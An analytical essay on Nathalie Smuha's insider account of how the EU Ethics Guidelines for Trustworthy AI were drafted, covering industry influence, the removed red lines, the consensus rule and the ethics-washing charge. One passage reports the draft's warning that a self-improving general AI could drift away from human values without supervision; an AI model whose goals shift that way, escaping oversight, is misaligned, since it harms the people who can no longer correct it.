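# Nathalie Smuha's insider account of the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

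## What is the article, and what are the Guidelines it describes?

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. A group of 52 experts wrote them at the request of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, and published them on 8 April 2019. Four months later Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who had coordinated the group, described how they were written in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (*Computer Law Review International*, volume 20, issue 4, pages 97 to 106). She also responded to the charge of "ethics washing", meaning the use of voluntary principles to delay or avoid binding law. The EU has since adopted a binding law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, so readers can now compare her defence with what followed.

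### Smuha's position

Smuha worked at DG Connect, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists her on its title pages as coordinator and as the contact for readers. When the article came out, she was a researcher and assistant lecturer in law at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Smuha discloses the Commission post in her first footnote and adds that she "writes in her own name", so the article does not commit the Commission or the expert group to its views.

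Smuha's position gave her knowledge that an outsider could not get from the published documents. For example, she reports that the members argued over one topic until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the camps on the most disputed points often mixed people from industry, academia and civil society.

Smuha's role also gave her something to defend, since she coordinated the work for the Commission, which chose the experts, set the deadline and asked for a non-binding text. She calls the criticism that the Guidelines are not binding "misplaced" if it is aimed at the group, which only carried out its mandate. That is fair to the members, but it makes the Commission responsible for the choice, and her view of the Commission is mostly favourable too. She does keep some distance, writing near the end that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will make proper use of the piloting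 phase, a trial in which organisations tested part of the Guidelines. She is well placed to report what happened in the meetings, but her verdict that the process was good carries less weight because the process was partly her own work.

### The 2018 strategy and the group's two tasks

In October 2017 the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission replied on 25 April 2018 with a strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The paper aimed to raise investment in AI and its use across the economy, to prepare for changes in work and education, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework".

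For its investment aim, the Commission cited estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was 2.4 to 3.2 billion euros in Europe and 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private spending in the EU to reach at least 20 billion euros by the end of 2020. Ethics guidelines belonged to the third aim. The Commission promised a draft by the end of 2018, on subjects such as fairness, safety, social inclusion, algorithmic transparency and the future of work. It called this a "first step" and wrote that self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks", while public authorities still had to make sure the legal framework protected fundamental rights. It would review existing laws "if necessary", so it left room for new law from the beginning without committing itself to any.

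On 9 March 2018, the European Commission announced the expert group and its task of proposing guidelines in a press release, *Commission kicks off work on marrying cutting-edge technology and ethical standards*. The members first met in June. They came from 28 countries and included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates.

The Commission asked the group for two documents. The Guidelines address "AI practitioners", the group's term for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, including those who do research or supply data for them, but not consumers and other end users. The Policy and Investment Recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, address the EU institutions and the member states. These recommendations, 33 by the European Commission's count, cover both competitiveness and regulation. Smuha insists that the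 two documents complement each other and that critics should not judge the first alone. The split explains much of the Guidelines' form, because a developer can change a product or appoint someone to supervise it, but only a legislator can oblige a competitor to do the same.

### Why the Commission wanted one European text

By 2018, Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and Germany had begun work on AI ethics as part of their national strategies, as had Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai. Private initiatives had produced sets of principles too, including the Asilomar Principles and the Montreal Declaration. Smuha thinks having so many was good for debate but made it hard for companies to know which rules to follow. A firm that sells the same product in many member states gains little from several national codes of ethics, and the EU exists in large part to spare firms that problem. The European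 Commission reasoned similarly in the policy paper welcoming the Guidelines. It wanted an ethical level playing field across the member states and expected public trust to give European AI companies a competitive advantage.

Smuha's other reason is that the existing texts were too abstract. The Commission asked the group to build on them and "rise above" them, so that an engineer who read that AI should respect human autonomy would also learn how to put that into practice. The members wanted to avoid a text that companies could endorse as an "empty PR-exercise".

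Ramak Molavi Vasse'i (2019) doubted that the world needed another set of guidelines. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same journal two months later, she pointed out that more than 80 sets already existed and that most came down to the same five to ten principles. She argued that more sets make it easier to engage in "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit what it already does. She would have preferred a direct appeal to human rights, which are already binding and which lawyers know how to weigh when they conflict.

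The Guidelines include part of her alternative, since the group derived its principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. She is also too severe when she writes that the Guidelines offer no guidance on conflicts. The final text has a section on trade-offs, under which an organisation should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Her worry about shopping is harder to answer, because a voluntary text cannot displace the other 80, and a company that dislikes it can adopt a milder one. The Commission's endorsement only gave the Guidelines more prestige than most of their rivals. Even so, Molavi Vasse'i grants that they are detailed and that companies can use them for training and internal standards. If the Guidelines improved on what existed, they did so mainly in their practical detail.

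### From principles to questions

The central notion is Trustworthy AI, which has three components. AI should be lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws. It should also be ethical, and it should be robust both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well. The main text has three chapters, which move from the abstract to the concrete. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) summarises them as foundations, requirements and an assessment list, 41 pages in all. They cover the ethical and robust components. The group took compliance with existing law for granted and did not try to restate the law.

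The first chapter contains four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people should be able to find out what a system is for and why it produced a given result. In the second chapter the group derives seven requirements from them. Smuha's outline and the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page give their content:

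1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about a system and can supervise it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate and reproducible results.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to them.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know when they are dealing with an AI.
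5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on the environment, society and democracy.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, organisations report negative effects, and people can obtain redress.

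Some of the requirements repeat the principles, as Molavi Vasse'i noticed. Fairness is in both lists, and explicability reappears as transparency. The third chapter, the assessment list, turns each requirement into questions for developers and deployers. A closing section gives examples of beneficial uses of AI and of "critical concerns", such as the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

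Human autonomy is one principle that readers can follow through all three chapters. In the first, the group writes that people who interact with AI systems must be able to keep "full and effective self-determination", and the systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them.

In the second chapter this becomes the requirement of human agency and oversight. Users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system well enough to make their own decisions about it, and someone should be able to supervise it. The group describes three forms of supervision. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and can decide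 whether and when to use it.

The assessment list then contains questions about this for the organisation to answer. Has it considered "the appropriate level of human control" for this particular system and use? Who is the human in control, and when and with what tools can that person intervene? Is there a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, and does it end all or part of the process, or hand control to a human?

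To answer these questions, a company that ranks job applicants with software, for example, has to name a recruiter who can overrule the ranking and say when he or she can do so. That is much more definite than a promise to respect autonomy. But the company decides what level of control is appropriate, the list has no pass mark, and nobody outside the company has to see the answers. Smuha is right that the group went further than a statement of principles, though how much further depends on the honesty of whoever fills in the list.

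### Can AI be trustworthy at all?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the Guidelines' central idea the week they came out. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), an opinion piece excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy corporation or government more effective at behaving unethically. From this he concluded that talk of Trustworthy AI was about developing future markets. In the same piece, he called the Guidelines the best text in the world on their subject.

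The conceptual objection has a long history in philosophy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces it to a distinction between trust and reliance. We rely on a thing when we expect it to work, but to trust a person is also to expect that person to honour a commitment or act out of goodwill. A machine that fails can therefore disappoint us but not betray us. On this view, someone who says she trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. Several of the writers Freiman discusses apply the point to AI. Mark Ryan proposed that policy-makers speak of "reliable AI" instead, and Joanna Bryson argued that when an AI system causes damage, we need to be able to hold the humans behind it to account. Their practical fear is that people who call a machine trustworthy will start to treat it as responsible for what it does, and will stop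 holding its makers responsible.

Smuha addresses the objection in a footnote, without naming Metzinger. She reports that the group added a paragraph to the final text after critics pointed out that trust belongs to relations between people. In it, the group explains that Trustworthy AI refers to whole socio-technical systems, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use the technology.

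This is a reasonable answer to the narrow point about words. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whom Freiman also discusses, hold that trust in AI systems makes sense as long as human agents are among those we trust, and the added paragraph meets that condition. Braun, Bleher and Hummel go further and reject the narrow account of trust altogether, noting that people speak sensibly of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. But in the passage Smuha quotes, the group still writes of "the trustworthiness of the AI system itself" alongside that of the people around it, which is the usage Ryan wanted to drop. Metzinger was writing about the published text, so he had seen the final wording, and it does not resolve his practical worry. If the people behind a system are part of what makes it trustworthy, a dishonest company's system fails the test however well it works,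 but under the Guidelines that same company fills in the assessment list.

Smuha argues that the drafting process was inclusive, because the Commission brought together experts from many fields and interest groups, and this group consulted the public on its draft. She also argues that good governance of AI needs both law and ethics, and that neither can replace the other. She presents the Guidelines as a starting point that the group expected to revise and that legislators might later use as a source for binding rules.

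## How were the Guidelines written, and what did the members fight over?

The Commission gave the expert group six months to produce a draft and three more to finish. Smuha lists nine meetings between 28 June 2018 and 19 March 2019, several lasting two days, with much online discussion in between. The members did not know each other's vocabulary at first. "Bias", for instance, means different things to computer scientists and ethicists.

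Smuha concedes that nine months was a very short time to write the Guidelines. Another Commission expert group, on digital change in the labour market, also had nine months, but it had nine members instead of 52. The AI group also had to write the Recommendations. The journalists Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that it broke off its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready. Members also complained about the timetable. Smuha argues that the technology was moving fast, that practitioners needed guidance soon, and that no amount of extra time would have produced a finished text on ethics.

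### The December draft and the consultation

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. The draft had five principles and ten requirements, which were reduced to four principles and seven requirements in the final version. The public was first given until 18 January 2019 to comment, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, but the consultation stayed open until 1 February, a little over six weeks in total. It received 506 contributions, according to Rugani (2023) in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*. Representatives of the member states commented separately at a meeting on 22 January.

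Smuha credits the consultation with two substantive changes. Commenters asked what an organisation should do when two principles conflict, so the group added the section on trade-offs. In the draft's summary, the group had only told practitioners to be mindful of such tensions and document them. Commenters also objected to the phrase "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" because they thought the framework should cover every system used in Europe, wherever it was made. Smuha compares this to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which also binds foreign companies that handle the data of people in Europe.

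Rugani adds two more changes. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, or "do good", because doing good is not a moral imperative in every case, such as in fundamental research. It also added the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Both changes came partly from within the group. The members had already discussed harm to the environment and to animals in the draft, under the principle of avoiding harm, so the consultation made the subject more prominent. Smuha names beneficence among the points on which the members disagreed most, so the commenters may only have helped settle an existing disagreement.

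On other points, the public comments contradicted each other and so didn't help. Some people found the draft too negative about AI, and others too optimistic. The public was as divided as the members over artificial general intelligence. The consultation made the Guidelines clearer and somewhat broader, but it left the hardest disputes to the members.

### Who was in the room

Smuha reports that the members came from 28 countries and that 44% were women, but not how many came from industry. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobby associations bring that to 26, half the group. They also counted ten members from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 for business, but out of a total of 56, with 21 academics, three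 public agencies and only six civil society organisations. The higher total may include people who joined later.

Six years after the Guidelines, Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, put industry's share of the seats at "approximately 50%". She should have given that figure in 2019, because her case for an inclusive process rests on who took part, and readers can learn little from a member's nationality or gender about whether strict rules would cost that member's employer money. She explains that companies were invited because they would be the ones applying the Guidelines voluntarily, which justifies a substantial presence but hardly half the seats.

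Some members objected at the time to the group's makeup. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that industry was too dominant in the group. The software company SAP, for example, had its own AI expert in the group and belonged to the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, which also had a seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that his organisation got in only when one of its member unions gave up a place. EUobserver also reports, from internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. A Commission spokesperson defended the selection, citing the members' range of disciplines and views and the balance of gender and geography.

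The counts also make the categories look more distinct than they are. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that this affected their advice. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because it said they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check what anyone disclosed.

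Companies held half the seats but did not always get their way. When Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, recalled that they did not object to the passage itself, but that Google's conduct in practice "made people mad".

### The red lines

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who later called Trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting red lines, things nobody should do with AI in Europe under any circumstances. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they held several workshops and settled on research into autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate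 in disguise.

Freshfields noted that an early leaked draft had a section titled "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft published on 18 December, the section was titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". There the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence admitted that its members "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed uses raised concerns. The title changed before the public consultation, so the consultation cannot explain the change.

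The December wording was still fairly strong. The members put the concerns in the first chapter, beside the principles, and wrote that "due care should be given to what should not be done with AI". They also backed a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on autonomous weapons. In the final version, the group moved the concerns to the closing section. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog that compared the two versions, says the final version calls for a "proportionate approach", with a careful ethical and legal assessment of any such system.

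Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that the industry representatives threatened to walk out: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, chiefly responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not reply to EUobserver. Metzinger lost this fight and was bitter about it, so his exact wording of the ultimatum deserves some caution. But the red lines do appear in the leaked draft, and Pachl, who had no part in drafting them, also blames industry for their removal.

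He slightly overstates the case when he says that no non-negotiable principles remain. The group states in the final text that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and the rule on trade-offs still bars a system for which no acceptable trade-off exists. This is a real limit, but it works differently from a red line. Suppose a police force wants to scan the faces of everyone entering a railway station. A red line against automated identification would have ruled this out in advance. Under the final text, the police force itself weighs security against privacy, and it has to stop only if it decides that no trade-off is acceptable. The members who wanted red lines didn't want that decision left to an organisation with an interest in the answer.

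### Artificial general intelligence

Smuha never mentions the red lines. She says the fiercest dispute was over artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can) and artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them). The members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting.

The December draft had discussed artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI in its main text, in a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns" that also covered artificial consciousness. The subsection gave a reason to worry about each. Conscious machines might suffer, and might have rights of their own. Moral agents could make it harder to hold humans responsible. A general AI that improved itself without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully,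 because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of improvement. The members who supported the passage accepted that all this was speculative and probably far away, but argued that a very small chance of very great harm still justifies some investment in understanding the risk.

Their opponents thought such scenarios unrealistic. According to Smuha, nearly everyone agreed that long-term risks should be assessed, but they disagreed about whether these scenarios counted as risks at all. That made compromise hard, because describing a danger more mildly doesn't satisfy someone who doubts that it exists. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. The passage was cut, leaving only a footnote recording that some members regard strong AI, artificial consciousness and the like as possible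 long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had worked with Metzinger on passages for the Guidelines late in the process, but none of them were kept. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". The footnote at least left a trace of the disagreement, whereas the dispute over the red lines left none. In December the group had openly told readers that it was divided over the critical concerns.

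### What the consensus rule did

Smuha argues that because the Guidelines had to be adopted by consensus, "not one stakeholder group could impose its views upon others". Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, and she takes this as proof of consensus.

A footnote in Smuha's account weakens the argument. The rules of procedure required the group to vote if it could not reach consensus. It never voted, but the members knew that a bloc with half the seats could have prevented a majority for anything it disliked. The members who wanted strict wording therefore had no better option if the talks failed.

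The larger difficulty is that under consensus no group can force a sentence into the text, but any group prepared to walk out can get one removed. Industry seems to have done this with the red lines. Dignum and Floridi did it with the passage on long-term risk, which suggests that two determined individuals were enough. In both cases the final wording was weaker. Metzinger could also have threatened to leave, but his threat would have carried less weight. The Commission needed companies to adopt a voluntary text, and one they had walked out on would have been nearly useless for that purpose. Smuha is right that nobody could impose a view, if imposing means adding something, but that does not mean the groups had equal influence over the result.

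The lack of dissenting opinions is also weak evidence of agreement. On the first page the members warn that not all of them agree with every statement, and Smuha explains that the consensus covered the document as a whole. Signing therefore meant that a member preferred this text to none. Metzinger signed, yet in his opinion piece of the same week, as excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, supported the aims of the Guidelines but stressed that they could "only be a first step".

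Smuha's other claim, that the camps on the most disputed points often cut across stakeholder groups, rests on two examples, artificial general intelligence and beneficence. The first supports her well, since the reported threats came from academics and the passage's chief defender was also an academic. Floridi's funding from Google complicates this a little, but nobody has shown that it determined his view, and many researchers without such funding shared his scepticism. The red lines fit her claim much less well. Bergmann, a company employee, helped draft them, but by all available accounts the pressure to remove them came from industry, while a consumer organisation and a digital rights group were among those who wanted them. Smuha's choice of examples made the group look less divided by interest than it was.

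### The piloting phase

The members were least confident about the third chapter, the assessment list. They had planned to test it before final publication on four use cases named in the draft (medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement), but by March 2019 they had run out of time. They proposed that organisations test the list after publication instead, and the Commission agreed. Smuha calls this a "unique solution". It made the trial public, but it also meant that the most practical part of the Guidelines, which was supposed to set them apart from dozens of rival texts, was published as a pilot version.

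The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission, registered organisations answered a survey, some gave in-depth interviews, and anyone could post feedback on the European AI Alliance, an online forum the Commission had set up alongside the expert group. The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year so the group could do this work. According to Rugani, more than 350 stakeholders took part. They were volunteers, so the trial could show whether willing organisations understood the questions but not how reluctant ones would answer them.

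Industry welcomed the coming trial. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the Guidelines came out, Bonefeld-Dahl praised it as "policy sandboxing" and said it would help to avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making". She had been co-rapporteur for the assessment list, so the head of an industry association had helped lead the writing of the questions companies would ask themselves. Smuha also compares the trial to a sandbox and commends it for "regulatory humility".

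On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). It is still a self-assessment, but it is longer and more detailed than the 2019 list, with added guidance on legal compliance and on procedures for specific risks. It is also available as an online tool.

Smuha left open whether the Commission would make proper use of all this in its policy-making. The dates are not encouraging, because the Commission published its White Paper on AI, the blueprint for later legislation, in February 2020, after the trial had closed but five months before the group presented the revised list. The Commission did refer to the trial in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. As Rugani points out, it described the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems as the result of two years of preparatory work, derived from the Guidelines and piloted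 by more than 350 organisations. The trial thus helped the Commission argue that its requirements were workable, but this was a modest use of the results, because the Commission could have made the same argument whatever feedback the participants had given. To show that it had learned from the trial, as Smuha hoped it would, the Commission would have had to name a rule that it changed because of the feedback.

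## Were the Guidelines a way to put off regulation?

Critics first made the charge of ethics washing two years before the Commission cited the trial in support of a binding law. No such law was in sight when they made it, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

Smuha defines ethics washing in a footnote citing Ben Wagner's 2018 chapter *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In her definition, organisations adhere to ethical principles as a "substitute" for regulation, specifically to avoid binding rules. Klöver and Fanta report a broader definition from Metzinger, in which companies engage in ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws, because the longer the debate lasts, the longer it takes for a law to disrupt their business. His examples include an AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook finances. He added that politicians sometimes do the same.

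The AI Act comes close to refuting the charge if ethics washing means replacing law, but it settles little if delaying law is enough, because the Act arrived in 2024 and might have arrived sooner without the Guidelines. Both definitions also require a motive, so a text that slowed legislation by accident would not count under either. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the Commission wanted in 2018.

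### The critics' case

In his opinion piece, excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". This is compatible with his praise of the Guidelines as the best text of their kind, since a good text makes a more convincing decoration. He wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", which no expert group could have supplied.

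Pachl of BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that voluntary guidance was "far too little". She raised questions that only a law can settle: which company is liable when several contributed to a product that causes harm, how people can defend themselves against an automated decision, and whether they have a right to know if they are talking to a machine. The Guidelines do ask organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but a consumer who was not told cannot enforce the Guidelines in court.

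Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat in the group, was more sympathetic. It endorsed the four principles and thought their basis in the EU Charter would make it easier to move to regulation later. It worried that with too much focus on ethics "we lose sight of the ultimate goal", which was enforceable law. A company can perhaps dismiss a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, but human rights must be respected in all circumstances. Access Now asked the Commission to map the existing laws that apply to AI, update those on safety, liability, consumers and data protection where needed, and state Europe's red lines.

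The most concrete evidence of delay is that the group broke off its discussion of new laws in November 2018 to finish the Guidelines. Klöver and Fanta reported in April 2019 that this work was still on hold, and concluded that DIGITALEUROPE and its member companies were "well served" by the pause. DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. Its head, Bonefeld-Dahl, was jointly responsible with Pachl for drafting the Recommendations, and the preliminary talks had already become heated.

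In this case work on ethics did displace work on law, but the delay was short. In December 2018 the group expected to deliver the Recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June. An earlier text would hardly have produced a law that spring, since a new Commission was due after the summer. The pause more probably limited how thoroughly the members could discuss legislation, because they published the Recommendations only eleven weeks after the Guidelines.

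### Smuha's reply

Smuha writes that many people who commented on the December draft complained that it mixed up ethics and law, which was confusing at best and at worst looked like ethics washing. The group set up a small legal task force to remove that impression. In the draft, Trustworthy AI had two components, the first of which combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles. The final version separates "lawful" from "ethical". The group also clarified the status of fundamental rights, which it had sometimes treated as moral entitlements and sometimes as rights that people can enforce in court. It stressed again that the Guidelines do not replace any present or future law.

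The separation was worth making, because a company can no longer present its legal duties as part of a voluntary ethics programme. The members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI had already included the disclaimer in their *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, where they wrote that they did not intend the text as a substitute for regulation, which they left to the Recommendations. They wrote this before the public consultation, which is evidence of their good faith. Still, stating that intention cannot stop a company from citing the Guidelines as a reason not to legislate. Access Now also complained that the group named lawfulness as a component of Trustworthy AI but gave no guidance on it.

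Smuha also says that the group only carried out its mandate. This clears the members of trying to put off regulation, but not the Commission. She adds that expert groups cannot make binding rules in any case. In 2019 she did not ask why the Commission had wanted a voluntary text.

She did so six years later, in a 2025 chapter on the AI Act written with the legal scholar Karen Yeung, which states that the Commission at that time "resisted calls for the introduction of new laws". The General Data Protection Regulation had only taken effect in 2018. Policymakers believed that it would guard against the risks of AI, and they could not easily call it outdated so soon. Technology companies were publishing their own codes of conduct and warning that regulation would stifle innovation and push Europe further behind the United States and China. The chapter presents the decision to convene the expert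 group as "in keeping with" that warning. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, also from 2025, states that "no new regulation was envisaged."

The Commission chose voluntary guidance partly because companies warned against binding rules, which is close to what Metzinger described and other critics suspected. It also wanted to give a new data protection law time to work, which is a respectable motive, and Smuha does not call the choice ethics washing. She coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so she probably knew in 2019 that it was reluctant to regulate, but her article does not mention this.

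Her third argument is that law and ethics are both necessary and neither is sufficient. She accuses those who object to the Guidelines being voluntary of conflating the two themselves. The group had wanted ethics as well as law because laws can lag behind technology, diverge from ethical norms, or be a poor tool for a particular problem. All of this is true, but the critics did not deny it. Access Now accepted that open ethical reflection has its place once an organisation has met its legal and human rights obligations, and Metzinger is himself an ethicist. The argument also supports the critics, because if ethics cannot substitute for law, the Guidelines could not fill any gap in the law in 2019, and people affected by such a gap had to wait for legislators.

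Finally, Smuha compares critics who look only at the Guidelines to someone who walks through a meadow in bloom and sees a single flower. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission reviewed them regularly and was speeding up some reviews because of AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new regulation. The reviews support her point best. In 2018 the Commission set up another expert group, on liability and new technologies, partly to assess whether to revise the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for defective products. So officials were already working on one of the questions Pachl raised.

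The remark about a moratorium proves very little, because a government can avoid legislating without announcing it. In Smuha's later account, the Commission held off new law without declaring that it was doing so.

### What the Recommendations asked for

Smuha puts most weight on the Recommendations, in which the same experts advised the EU on legislation. For public bodies, as Smuha summarised the text in 2025, the group wanted adherence to the Guidelines to become mandatory. For private companies, it asked the Commission to consider several obligations:

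- assessing whether a system is trustworthy, including its effects on fundamental rights
- consulting the people and groups it affects
- making the system traceable and auditable, and submitting to oversight before it comes into use
- ensuring effective redress

The members wanted stricter rules for greater risks. For applications with "unacceptable" risks or threats of substantial harm, they recommended a precautionary approach, which broadly means acting against a serious danger before it is fully proven.

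Under the Guidelines, the company that ranks job applicants with software could choose whether to answer the assessment list. If legislators had adopted these proposals, it might have had to carry out the assessment, keep records that an auditor could follow, and give rejected applicants a way to seek redress.

Some of the lost red lines also came back. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from an organisation whose founders helped write the text it summarises, lists a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, limits on automated lethal weapons, and a call to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. Metzinger and Bergmann's list had included both citizen scoring and autonomous weapons.

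But the wording was often cautious. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the group advised policymakers to map and evaluate existing laws and to "consider" the need for new ones. It said data protection law might be too strict about researchers' access to public data and too weak in exempting non-personal data from transparency rules. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) complained that much of the report simply recommended further study and that its limits on emotion-tracking technology were "maddeningly vague". It also noted that Metzinger and Hidvegi had publicly condemned the result.

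Access Now, Hidvegi's organisation, explained its objection in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*. It thought the overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible, putting this ahead of precautions. But it applauded the proposed ban on mass citizen scoring and the call for specific criteria for red lines. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) found "significant deficits", including a failure to acknowledge who holds power over the infrastructure of the digital economy.

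One of Smuha's quotations is weaker evidence than she suggests. She cites the statement by the members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI that the Guidelines were a first step but "not enough". In the full sentence, from the group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, they wrote that the Guidelines were not enough to ensure that Europe obtains the benefits of Trustworthy AI. That is an argument for investment and skills at least as much as for law, and governance and regulation together were only one of the eight areas the document covers.

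Even so, the Recommendations are good evidence that the group's members didn't mean the Guidelines to replace law. The text contains a proposed ban and a list of possible legal duties, even though industry held half the seats and the head of its main lobby association helped lead the drafting. The Commission also deserves some credit for having asked for advice on policy and legal issues from the start, though it was free to ignore that advice.

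### From the pledge to the proposal

In July 2019, a few weeks after the group published the Recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become Commission president, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence" within her first 100 days in office. Smuha mentions this only in a footnote, though it was the best evidence she had in August 2019 that legislation would follow the Guidelines.

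The Commission took office in December and published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, within the 100 days, but a White Paper sets out ideas for consultation and is not a legislative proposal. Under the Commission's plan, only high-risk AI systems would face new obligations, which officials modelled on the Guidelines' seven requirements. Providers would have to show that these systems met the rules before selling them, as makers of toys and medical devices already do. As Smuha later wrote, the Commission ignored the group's advice to take a precautionary approach to unacceptable harm. MIT Technology Review reported that a leaked draft had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published paper called only for a "broad European debate".

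Two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. The Commission had published its paper without waiting for the group's final results and had not sent the members a copy, so they read about it in the press. They wrote that the paper had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals or mentioned them only in passing. It left out autonomous weapons and the proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

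Metzinger and Coeckelbergh did praise some of the planned law, above all the checks before sale. In 2019, Metzinger had accused the EU of using ethics to avoid law. Now the Commission was preparing a law, and he and Coeckelbergh objected that ethics had disappeared from it. They also thought that dividing AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors was too crude, because applications move between sectors and anything not clearly marked as high-risk could escape the checks. These were serious objections, but in making them, the two took for granted that a law was coming.

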